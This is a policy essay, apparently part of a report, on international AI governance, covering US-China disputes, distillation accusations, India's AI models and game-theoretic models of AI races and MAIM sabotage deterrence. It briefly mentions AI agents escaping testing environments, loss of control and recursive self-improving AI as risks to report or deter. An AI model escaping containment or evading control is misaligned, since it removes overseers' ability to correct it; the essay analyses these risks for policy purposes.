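The Chinese and American governments disagreed about how to govern AI internationally. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United Nations should help countries share good practice, not build a global regulatory scheme. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer cooperation but attacked countries that band together in a "petty us-versus-them clique" over technology, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He also said large technology companies should submit to legal regulation and public oversight.

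Fu in effect represented the Chinese developers that day. He could commit China to a position, which no company could. But he couldn't tell the Council what DeepSeek tests for before it releases a model, or whether an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face had happened inside Moonshot. Only the companies have such details, and a rule for reporting incidents depends on them.

### China's role in technical standards

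Chinese companies and officials are far more active in the international bodies that write technical standards. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), the State Administration for Market Regulation said in November that the country had taken the lead in writing that many. Of these, 29 cover general subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 cover particular uses such as smart cities and manufacturing. China has also worked with other countries on a guideline for the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and the deliberate corruption of models.

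The count comes from the agency that does the standards work, and it doesn't show how many companies follow the standards. Most of the standards also concern ordinary industrial uses, such as managing a city's water, rather than whether a model can deceive its testers. Still, the count is evidence that Chinese developers can work under shared rules. National delegations propose drafts and vote on them in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, so Chinese experts have a formal say there that SAFA's plans don't yet offer them.

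If SAFA writes the tests for frontier models while China promotes its own through international standards bodies, a developer in Brazil or Kenya could face two sets of requirements. Fu warned at the Council that technological blocs would produce incompatible standards. He was criticising Washington, but a separate set of Chinese tests would cause the same problem.

### The dispute over distillation

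American labs accuse several of the Chinese companies they might otherwise invite to join them of distilling American models without permission. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

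A lab can look for signs of distillation in its own traffic, such as groups of accounts sending huge numbers of systematic questions, but it can't see what the same people are asking its competitors. In April 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI began sharing information about such attempts through the FMF, according to City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*, which cited Bloomberg. City AM described the effort as a way to protect the companies' commercial edge against cheaper Chinese models. OpenAI had already warned the American government that DeepSeek and others were extracting value from American systems.

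On September 8th, three American security agencies took up the complaint, accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July. They are right that it is standard, but that defense doesn't address the question of permission. American labs aren't in a strong position to press that question, since they trained their own models on a great deal of text whose authors never agreed to it.

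How much Chinese developers gain from distillation is also in dispute. Reuters reported in November that an American official considered it the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation can't be the whole explanation, because developers can't learn a closed model's design from its answers, and the Stanford brief found that Chinese labs had put much of their effort into designs that need less computing power.

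Distillation matters somewhat for safety because it lets a developer copy a model's abilities without its safeguards, and because it shortens the delay on which an American-only rule depends. If blocking distillation lengthened the delay in the worked example from six and a half months to nine, the American rule would achieve 37.5% of what a universal rule would, up from 27%. That would be a real gain, but most of the loss from leaving China out would remain.

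Accusations of distillation don't justify excluding Chinese developers from every part of an American-led body. Keeping them out of the FMF won't stop them from distilling models, because they can do it through ordinary customer accounts. The agencies named six companies, and an accusation against DeepSeek is no reason to refuse a Chinese developer they didn't name. None of the FMF's published membership conditions mentions distillation.

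An accusation of distillation justifies keeping a company out of some conversations. Members would have good reason to withhold the signs that labs use to detect distillation, as well as details of new ways to defeat a model's safeguards, which could help the company extract more from the model. The same worry hardly applies to agreeing on what a test for biological weapons should measure, or to reporting that an AI agent has escaped from its testing environment.

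A Chinese company that joined the FMF would be entering a safety forum that now also shares information about Chinese companies, on behalf of competitors who want to protect their sales. If separate organisations handled the two kinds of work, the labs could keep defending their models while Chinese developers took part in the safety work. As long as the FMF does both, its members will find it hard to convince anyone in Beijing that they turned a Chinese company away for safety reasons.

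## Indian developers and India's choices

Chinese developers matter to an American-led body because their models can make its rules ineffective within months. No Indian developer can do that yet, so any claim India has to take part in AI governance must rest on something other than the danger of its models. The strength of that claim depends partly on what Indian developers have built and how fast they are improving.

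### Developers backed by the IndiaAI Mission

The Indian government launched the IndiaAI Mission, its national AI programme, in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion). More than four-fifths of the money is for computing power, new models and finance for start-ups, according to the Financial Express's *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. By August 2026 the mission had chosen 20 proposals for Indian models and approved subsidised computing for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

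Private cloud companies supply most of the chips, and the government pays part of the rent. Developers pay ₹65 (about 75 cents) an hour, according to PIB, the government's press office. By June 2026 the pool held more than 45,000 chips.

The mission's developers had released these models, among others, by the end of November 2026:

| Developer | Model | Parameters | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI | Sarvam 105B | 105 billion | 22 Indian languages and English |
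| Soket AI | EKA-1 | 26 billion | More than 100, Indian and foreign |
| BharatGen | Param2 | 17 billion | 22 Indian languages |
| Gnani.ai | Inya VoiceOS, for speech | 5 billion | 6, with 12 planned |
| Chariot | Chariot-1, for text and speech | Not stated | Speech in English and 10 Indian languages |

Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up founded in 2023, built the largest of them. The company's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes training the model entirely in India on 12 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The model sends each token through a few of its 128 specialised sub-networks, so it uses only about a tenth of its parameters at a time, which reduces the computing power needed to run it. Sarvam had based an earlier model on one from the French company Mistral, and critics asked whether that counted as Indian AI, according to Business Standard's *Why Sarvam's new 105B model marks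 a shift* (2026).

The mission gave Sarvam access to 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips and nearly ₹99 crore (about $11 million) in subsidies, as The Hans India's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B models, claims edge over global rivals* reported. In June 2026 the company raised $234 million from private investors at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to Sarvam AI's *Announcing Series B* (2026).

BharatGen is a non-profit consortium of nine academic institutions led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. It has received the mission's largest grant, ₹1,059 crore (about $120 million), according to Mint's *India must build foundational AI models or risk becoming a mere consumer*. Its founder told The Federal, in *India's focus shifting from AI adoption to production* (2026), that it had about 60 full-time engineers. BharatGen gives away its models so that hospitals, courts and government offices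 can run them on their own machines.

The mission has been slow to spend its money. The government spent ₹19 crore in the first financial year, cut the second year's allocation from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore, and set aside ₹1,000 crore for the third. Together, these sums for three of the mission's five years make up less than a fifth of its total budget. Financial Express also cites an October analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, which found that nearly 80% of the mission's chips sat unused. Few Indian start-ups train models, and most build their products on foreign cloud services.

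A company that wants to train a large model may still be short of chips. That takes thousands of chips connected in one place, and the mission's pool is spread across 15 suppliers. In October, Sarvam was still assembling such a cluster for its next model while much of the mission's pool was reportedly idle.

### How far Indian models are from the frontier

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave Sarvam 105B a score of 18 on its Intelligence Index, which averages results on many benchmarks. Four open-weight models of similar size scored between 22 and 33, according to the company's *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had the highest score of any model, 51, when version 4.0 of the index came out, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*.

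Sarvam's own comparison is more favorable. On several tests, its model roughly matched models that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek had released in spring 2025, nine or ten months earlier. But most of the American models Sarvam chose were the smaller, cheaper ones in their families. Sarvam's model was probably well over a year behind the best models.

The most telling result for safety is on TerminalBench Hard, which tests how well a model can do difficult computer tasks by typing commands. Sarvam 105B completed 1.5% of the tasks, while a similar-sized model from China's Zhipu completed 20.5%. An AI agent needs this skill to break into computer systems on its own, so Sarvam's model is very unlikely to be capable of dangerous hacking.

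Sarvam released an improved version, Sarvam-105B-1711, on 22 November. Kanchwala reports in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that it averaged 73.9 on eight benchmarks for conversational agents, against 74.0 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, at less than a fifth of the price. This is a good result for an Indian company that wants a cheap assistant. But Flash-Lite is Google's lightweight line, and matching it doesn't put Sarvam near the frontier.

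Sarvam's next model will have about a trillion parameters and is meant for coding, cybersecurity and science. Mint's *Sarvam’s trillion-parameter model to cost $150-200 million, says co-founder Pratyush Kumar* (2026) put its cost at $150–200 million, less than 1% of the $25 billion or more that Astral Codex Ten gave as the cost of training a top model. Sarvam hopes to release it in February 2027, but in October Kumar said training would take three to four months once the cluster was ready. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 already had about a trillion parameters in April 2026. BharatGen is the only other Indian developer attempting a model of this size.

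### Why India's case differs from China's

Excluding India is a much smaller loss for an American-led body today than excluding China, because an Indian model gives attackers little that they couldn't already download elsewhere. The reasons to include India are its languages, users and engineers, and what its developers may build later.

Language is the strongest of these grounds. Outlook Business' *Tokens, Talent and Sarvam AI's Big Fight to Build a Frontier LLM* reports that Indian languages made up only around 1% of the data Western companies used to train their models. As the United Nations panel noted, models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data. Someone therefore has to test them in Indian languages.

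Indian developers know things about these languages that a tester in San Francisco could easily miss. For example, many people type Hindi or Tamil in Roman letters. Sarvam therefore translated 110 test prompts into 22 languages and wrote each one in both the native script and Roman letters, making 4,840 prompts in all. These measure the quality of answers, not their safety, but a safety test could copy the method. A safeguard that works only in the native script would be easy to get round. (Sarvam used an American model, Gemini 3, to judge the answers.)

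Models also cost more to use in Indian languages, because they divide Indian words into more tokens than necessary and customers pay by the token. Chariot's developers built a shared alphabet that reduces 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts to 350 letters. OpenAI's system needs up to 2.5 times as many tokens as Chariot's for the same text, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Complying with rules that require a model to check its own work, or a second model to monitor it, would cost more in Hindi than in English for the same reason.

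India's users have a good claim to be heard, but that claim doesn't really extend to Indian developers. Kumar says that India uses a few trillion tokens a day and imports most of them, so Indians will suffer when a foreign model fails. The same is true of Indonesians and Brazilians. A government or consumer group is better placed to speak for these users than a developer like Sarvam, which might prefer lighter rules than its customers would.

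More than six million people work in India's technology industry, but very few of them have trained a large model from scratch. Outlook Business reports that almost everyone who can do this works in Silicon Valley, where Sarvam opened an office in 2025 to recruit them. Just 15 people led the work on Sarvam 105B. But checking a model for unsafe answers in Tamil takes different skills, and India has many more people who could learn to do it.

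Future capacity is the least certain ground for including Indian developers. Indian AI start-ups raised $1.3 billion in 2025, only 0.6% of the world's private equity and venture funding. But two Indian developers are planning trillion-parameter models, and India could plausibly produce a dangerous model within a few years, particularly if one of these developers is training its model for cybersecurity. It would be easier to agree on tests with them before they have a product to protect.

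### Indian developers and the frontier requirement

Most of these grounds don't count under membership rules based on frontier capability. From mid-December 2026, a model will have to outperform GPT-5.2 to qualify as a frontier model under the FMF's twelve-month rule. Sarvam 105B scored about a third of what GPT-5.2 did on the Artificial Analysis index, and nothing suggests that the November version has closed the gap.

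The FMF has sensible reasons for this rule. A company without a frontier model has little experience of frontier risks to share, and each new member increases the chance that details of a weakness will leak. These reasons justify excluding Sarvam from confidential exchanges about flaws in closed American models, but not from decisions about how to test a model in Bengali, because a company's knowledge of Bengali doesn't depend on how many chips it owns.

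A company may also qualify for the FMF by deploying frontier models at scale, and Sarvam has started to run other developers' models. On 16 November it launched Token Factory, which runs open-weight models on chips in India. It was already processing more than 450 billion tokens a day through DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sarvam AI Co-founder Clarifies Use of Chinese Models Amid Controversy*. It also offers models from Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba. If the FMF accepted any of these models as frontier, the best argument for admitting an Indian company would depend on Chinese technology.

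Token Factory also weakens the claim that Indian companies pose no frontier risk. Most attackers would have to rent the largest open-weight models from a hosting company. If an American rule for hosts didn't apply in Bengaluru, attackers could rent the models there, even if no Indian developer ever built a dangerous one.

### The New Delhi summit and its commitments

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the latest in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. The United States and China both endorsed its declaration. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) put the total number of endorsing countries and international organisations at 88, and Vikaspedia, an Indian government information site, later gave 91.

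The declaration won such wide agreement because it required little. It sets out voluntary principles under seven headings, such as wider access to AI resources, trusted systems and economic growth, and emphasises respect for national sovereignty. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises Indias Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) observed that safety was not a core theme, unlike at Bletchley. China endorsed the text, but *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* cites one participant as saying that hardly any Chinese attended, because the summit overlapped with Chinese New Year.

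The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which AI developers announced on 19 February, are more relevant to an American-led body. The Asia Group names four Indian participants: Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket. It also names Cohere and all six members of the FMF, but no Chinese company.

The participants made two commitments, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. One was to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use AI, to help governments make policy on subjects such as jobs. The other was to improve the evaluation of models in different languages and settings. The first could be useful to India because American companies hold most of the data on how Indians use their models. The second covers the subject on which Indian developers have the most to teach.

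Every FMF member was thus willing to make commitments alongside Indian companies that don't meet the FMF's own standard. But the two commitments are voluntary, and neither concerns cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. Nobody appears to have published a progress report on them by early December 2026. If the companies never follow through on them, the Indian signatories will have gained little beyond being named as signatories.

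### Pax Silica, WAICO and the September statement

India made its clearest move towards the United States at the same summit by joining Pax Silica, the American-led group on chip and AI supply chains. Fortune (2026) described this as a sign of warmer relations after a dispute over India's purchases of Russian oil. An American official told the summit that no country could supply all its own AI technology, but that independent nations needed "strategic autonomy", which America wanted to help them achieve.

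India's dependence on imported chips gives it an obvious reason to join. Jitin Prasada, a minister, told parliament in August that the country's AI computing relied on chips from global suppliers, and that the government knew the risks of having so little capacity at home. The National reported that Indian representatives attended the November signing in San Francisco of a Pax Silica declaration on protecting sensitive technology.

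In July India stayed out of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the intergovernmental body that China set up in Shanghai. The Indian government doesn't appear to have explained its decision publicly. Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained* points to tensions between the two countries and says that India gave up a seat in discussions with many developing economies. Pakistan, India's other main rival, is a founding member, which probably made joining less attractive.

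Indian commentators also worry about dependence on China. Sorabh Bajaj of FLAME University told Outlook Business that WAICO could give developing countries quick access to AI but might lock them into someone else's technology. In the Hindustan Times, Syed Akbaruddin, a former Indian ambassador to the United Nations, accepted that India could work with China on some subjects, as long as it didn't rely on Chinese platforms for critical infrastructure or sensitive public systems.

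India may get some of the practical benefits of WAICO without joining. According to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*, President Xi Jinping also promised AI centres for members of BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and India belongs to both. But as a non-member, India won't help write WAICO's rules.

India also didn't sign a September statement in which about 20 states and the European Union called for AI to stay under human control. The government doesn't seem to have given a public reason for this either. A defence and technology adviser writing in The Indian Express suggested that India should join any open framework, but accept oversight only in return for fair access to computing power and models. If officials think the same way, they may have been unwilling to support oversight without a promise of access. Officials may also have seen little value in a statement that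 neither the United States nor China had signed.

### The debate over national AI capacity

The demand for Indian models grew stronger in June 2026, when American export controls cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models for more than two weeks. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, called technology "the ultimate weapon" and said globalisation was dead. Sarvam's founders felt vindicated. The company announced its fundraising deal only three days after the controls began, so investors must have been negotiating before then, although Outlook Business links the fundraising to the controls.

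People who want India to build its own models argue that a country can't control technology it doesn't understand. BharatGen's founder, Ganesh Ramakrishnan, says that developers fully understand a model only by building one from scratch. But India may spend heavily on models worse than those it can download for free. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, corporate adviser Srinath Sridharan and security researcher Anand Venkatanarayanan object that the government is picking champions without creating an industry around them. The idle chips support their objection.

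Indian models also run on foreign hardware. Sarvam uses Nvidia's chips, and the start-up ZenteiQ trained its Dhīr models on Google's. Building models at home therefore doesn't end India's dependence on the United States, but it does reduce it, because Washington can block new chip sales much more easily than it can switch off chips already in Indian data centres.

Running other countries' open-weight models is cheaper and faster. S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's IT ministry, warned in October that closed foreign models could take Indian data abroad and learn from it, according to Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*. An open model running on an Indian machine avoids that problem. Kumar makes the same case for Token Factory in Rediff's *Sarvam AI Co-Founder Counters Social Media Scrutiny On Token Factory* (2026), adding that local machines respond faster. Critics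 complained that a subsidised company was selling Chinese AI, but the government saw no contradiction, and Kumar said that Sarvam had paid for the chips itself.

This approach leaves India dependent on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best models. Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to them. India could keep the models it already has, but they would soon fall behind newer ones. India would also have to do much of the safety testing itself, because Chinese developers publish little of theirs.

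Closer alignment with Washington offers better access to chips, investment and the strongest models. But India had been in Pax Silica for about four months when it lost access to Anthropic's models along with everyone else. Pax Silica covers supply chains and never guaranteed access to models, so the United States broke no promise. Still, the episode suggests that partnership gives India little protection when American officials decide a model is too dangerous to share.

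Krishnan prefers a "judicious mix" of measures to preserve India's strategic autonomy. The government is pursuing all of these approaches, which makes sense while nobody knows which countries will restrict access next. Indian companies already rely on Chinese models, so the combination would be much harder to maintain if Washington asked its Pax Silica partners to stop using them.

Akbaruddin also wants India to lead other developing countries. He proposes that it use the New Delhi declaration to seek subsidised computing, joint safety tests and safeguards for public services in many languages. India's experience with 22 official languages would help countries with similar needs. However, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Malaysia have already joined WAICO, and China has more computing power and stronger models to offer them.

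India's record at home is another obstacle. Akbaruddin himself says that India's enforceable rules for high-risk uses of AI in government have lagged. In October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised that a consultation paper on AI regulation would come out the following month. The country has started work on an AI safety institute, but the IndiaAI Mission allots only ₹20 crore (about $2.4 million) over five years to safe and trusted AI, or 0.2% of its budget. India would need to spend far more to test models for other countries as well as for itself.

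## How concentration in one country could lead to great-power rivalry

India can combine American chips, Chinese open-weight models and models of its own partly because it is too far behind the frontier to threaten anyone. China has more to lose than India from a lasting American lead in AI, and much more power to challenge it.

Great-power rivalry is a long contest in which some of the world's strongest states treat each other as security threats and judge their dealings by who gains more. Commercial competition has lower stakes. When DeepSeek takes customers from OpenAI, OpenAI loses revenue, but the US government has no reason to fear an attack. An arms race is narrower than a rivalry because it consists only of states building up weapons in response to each other. Rivals also compete through trade, alliances and technical standards, and can go years without an arms race.

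A race for a new technology also differs from a race to build more of an existing weapon. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that the winner may become more powerful very suddenly. The work can also endanger everyone, including countries that aren't racing. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was improbable, but some kept worrying until the first test in 1945. The United States had pressed ahead partly because it feared a German bomb, which never came close to completion.

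### The steps from concentration to rivalry

The argument that concentration leads to rivalry has five steps:

1. Frontier AI gives the state that has it a large military and economic advantage.
2. One state holds most of the capacity to build it.
3. Other states can't be sure how that state will use its advantage, and it can't make them a promise they can rely on.
4. Other powerful states therefore race to catch up, obstruct the leader or form alliances against it.
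5. The leader sees these responses as hostile and guards its lead more closely, which confirms the others' fears.

The United States clearly holds most of the world's AI capacity for now, with roughly three-quarters of its compute, but how large an advantage this gives is much less clear. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could invent new weapons so quickly that it would dominate its rivals, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons. Few people would dispute the more modest claim that frontier AI helps with hacking, logistics and aiming drones, but that gives other states reason to spend more on AI rather than to panic.

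Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Leaders may act on that claim whether or not it is true.

The argument that concentration leads to great-power rivalry is better understood as a claim that it makes an existing rivalry worse. The United States and China were at odds over Taiwan and trade long before either had a frontier model, so concentration can't be the whole cause.

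### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe, so the other responds in kind, even if neither wants a war. For example, an American lab might train a model to find flaws in hospital software so that hospitals can fix them. The same model could find flaws in China's power grid, and Chinese officials can't tell from outside which use the United States intends. If China builds a similar model to protect itself, American officials can't tell how China intends to use it.

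In *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that this problem is less severe when defence has the advantage over attack, and when other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A fortress meets both conditions because it is hard to capture and can't be moved to attack another state.

AI does badly on the second condition. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, disagree about much else but mostly accept that rivals will find AI hard to observe. Satellites can count missile silos, but progress in AI happens in code, data and private computing clusters. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that military and civilian systems are often functionally identical. An inspector checking for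 military use would also have to look through a country's commercial secrets.

It is unclear whether AI favours attack. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, guesses that it will help defenders on the battlefield, because attackers have to cross open ground and better surveillance makes them easier to hit. He also thinks that if both sides can penetrate each other's computers, neither will trust a complicated attack to work as planned. But he allows that one side might gain the ability to disable the other's communications while protecting its own, which would greatly help an attacker, at least for a while.

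The security dilemma is one reason to worry about all-American safety bodies. The FMF's members exchange information about cyberattack capabilities and keep it confidential, so that criminals can't use it. To Chinese officials, this could look like six American companies pooling what they know about hacking. A Chinese member would at least see what the meetings were for. Without one, Chinese officials have to guess whether the intent is hostile.

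Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether a faster race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, would be safer. Kreps thinks it would, because it would shorten the most dangerous period, when nobody knows how close anyone else is to AGI. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks speed is the danger because developers cut corners to keep up. Kreps's argument depends on governments being able to follow each other's progress through published tests and the size of computing clusters. If they can't, a faster race only leaves less time to correct a mistake, so Brundage's argument is stronger as long as the most capable models stay inside the labs that built them.

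### Preventive motives when power shifts

Suspicion alone doesn't explain why states would attack each other. War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that roughly agree on who would win should both prefer a settlement that reflects the likely result. Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that a major obstacle to such a settlement is that a state whose power is growing can't commit to being generous later.

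For example, two states might share something worth 100 a year for ten years. A war would cost each side 100 and give the winner all of it for the remaining years. Today each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 400 from fighting (half of 1,000, minus the 100 cost). An equal split would give each 500, so neither should want a war.

Now suppose one state is about to finish an AI system that will raise its chance of winning a war to 90% next year. Its rival would then have a 10% chance of winning the remaining 900, which is worth 90, less than the cost of fighting, so the stronger state could take everything from then on. Even if the stronger state gave up its whole share of the first year, the weaker state would get only 100 by waiting, compared with 400 by fighting now. The stronger state would willingly promise an equal split for all ten years, since each state would get 500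 instead of 400, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it had the system.

Whether the weaker state fights depends on how far its chance of winning is going to fall. If it were going to fall only to 45%, the state could expect 305 from the later years and up to 100 from the first, for a total of up to 405, just enough to make waiting worthwhile. If it were going to fall to 40%, the total would be up to 360 and the state would fight.

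Robert Powell, another political scientist, found the same mechanism behind several kinds of conflict (Powell 2006). These include preventive war, which a state starts to avoid fighting later from a weaker position, and pre-emptive attack, which it launches to gain the advantage of striking first. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state builds it.

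This argument holds even if everyone understands American intentions correctly. A president could sincerely promise never to use AI to coerce China, and the Chinese government could believe it, but the promise wouldn't bind the next president. Private safety bodies can't solve this problem because, although SAFA's auditors might confirm that a model behaved well, they couldn't commit the American government to anything.

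### Chokepoints as leverage

Concentration also lets the leading state hurt others without using force, as Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Networks such as those for international payments tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users want to connect where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman called the "panopticon effect", or cut someone off, which they called the "chokepoint effect". In 2012, for example, the payments network SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

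AI has several such hubs, including Nvidia's chip designs, the big cloud companies and the strongest closed models, and all of them are subject to American law. A government that depends on them has a reason to look for alternatives even if it trusts Washington today, because Washington can cut off access in a day and a substitute takes years to build. This explains why friendly countries such as India and Canada want their own models. The security dilemma explains it much less well, since neither country expects an American attack.

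Using a chokepoint also tends to weaken it. Companies that lose access become potential customers for whoever builds a replacement, and others start planning in case they lose access too.

The United States doesn't control every hub in the AI chip supply chain. ASML's chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands, and TSMC makes most of the best chips in Taiwan, well within reach of China's armed forces. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. The American lead is less secure than it looks from the country's share of the world's compute, because a rival that felt threatened could target these hubs.

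A safety body could also become a chokepoint if developers needed its approval to sell in the United States, as they eventually would under Hassabis's July framework. The testers might care only about safety, but the power to withhold approval is useful for other purposes, and a foreign government would have to consider who might control that power later. SAFA would have much less of this power because no law backs it.

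### A model of teams racing to build AI

A race to build powerful AI can be dangerous even if nobody fights. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show why. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

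A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose one of *n* teams reduces its safety by a tiny amount, *d*. Its chance of winning rises by *d*/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains *dse*/µ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by *d*, which costs it *d*/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens when

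*s* = µ/(*en*)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also modelled the case where every team knows the others' capabilities. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster, while a leader 0.8 ahead runs a 20% risk. The table gives the overall chance of disaster from their formulas, with µ at 1.

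| Enmity and information | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities unknown | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity 1, capabilities known to all | 67% | 83% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities unknown | 0% | 60% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities known to all | 42% | 67% |

These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody knows the real values of µ or *e*. The comparisons between them are more useful. Less enmity always reduces the risk, and adding teams usually increases it. (There is an exception when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners.)

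The model treats each company as a separate team whatever country it is in, so five American companies racing each other are still five teams. Concentrating companies in one country reduces the danger only if there is less enmity between companies in the same country, or if a government or a joint body can get them to act together.

### Wide leads and narrow leads

In later models, a wide gap isn't always safer than a narrow one, even if the leader's safety rises with its lead.

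Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to a model of a race between two states. The state with the higher score usually wins, and it wins more reliably as what they call decisiveness increases. A state with a lead of 0.2 has a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and a 98% chance when it is 20. More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves a state's chances.

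In this model, two states compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but both cut safety drastically if they discover that they are close. Public information is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is high, above about 6 in the case the researchers plot. The researchers illustrate the danger with the space race. The United States wasn't in a hurry to launch a satellite until the Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit in October 1957. After a failed attempt that December, the United States launched its own satellite within four months of Sputnik.

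*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, examines how the state that is behind in a technology race will act. If that state is only moderately hostile or not very capable, it won't use a risky technology unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. But a highly hostile state that is fairly close behind will gamble on an unsafe version, because that is its only chance of winning. In that case, the shared risk falls if it catches up.

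India, which is far behind and on fair terms with Washington, fits the description of a state that holds back. China is harder to place. Its shortage of compute makes the gap look wide, but its best AI systems are only months behind. If the gap between systems matters more than the gap in compute, and hostility is high, China is close to the case where the trailing state takes the biggest risks. The most worrying arrangement in these models is therefore one leader with a capable and hostile rival close behind, which is more likely to produce a race than a complete monopoly is.

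The gap between the leading state and the one behind it also affects whether they can make a deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact is self-enforcing because each side loses something by breaking it. But when the rewards of being first are high, it works only if the gap is neither too wide nor too narrow.

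*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes conditions in which even the prospect of a large disaster doesn't stop a race to deploy AI. If a disaster would hurt every player no matter who caused it, a state that expects its rival to deploy anyway can't protect itself by waiting, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its choice. This reasoning depends heavily on what each state expects of the other, and it fails if waiting would persuade the other to wait too.

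Safety research doesn't always reduce danger. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that making a technology somewhat safer can tempt states to deploy a version they would otherwise have left alone. If an American body published a partial fix for a dangerous kind of AI, it could tempt developers at home and abroad to deploy that kind of AI.

### Deterrence by sabotage

None of these models lets a state attack its rival's project, but in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to do so. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's AI chief. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

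"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that no great power will let another build an AI that could dominate it or escape everyone's control. A threatened state will sabotage the project first, starting with covert operations that spoil training runs and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. Since every state knows this, none should dare to bid for dominance. States could make the arrangement more stable by agreeing on the order in which they would escalate, saying which projects would provoke an attack, and letting each other inspect their AI work.

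The clearest trigger that Hendrycks and colleagues propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research on their own and each generation designs the next. This could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would be feasible because frontier data centres are too large and too hot to hide underground, and because most labs have lax security.

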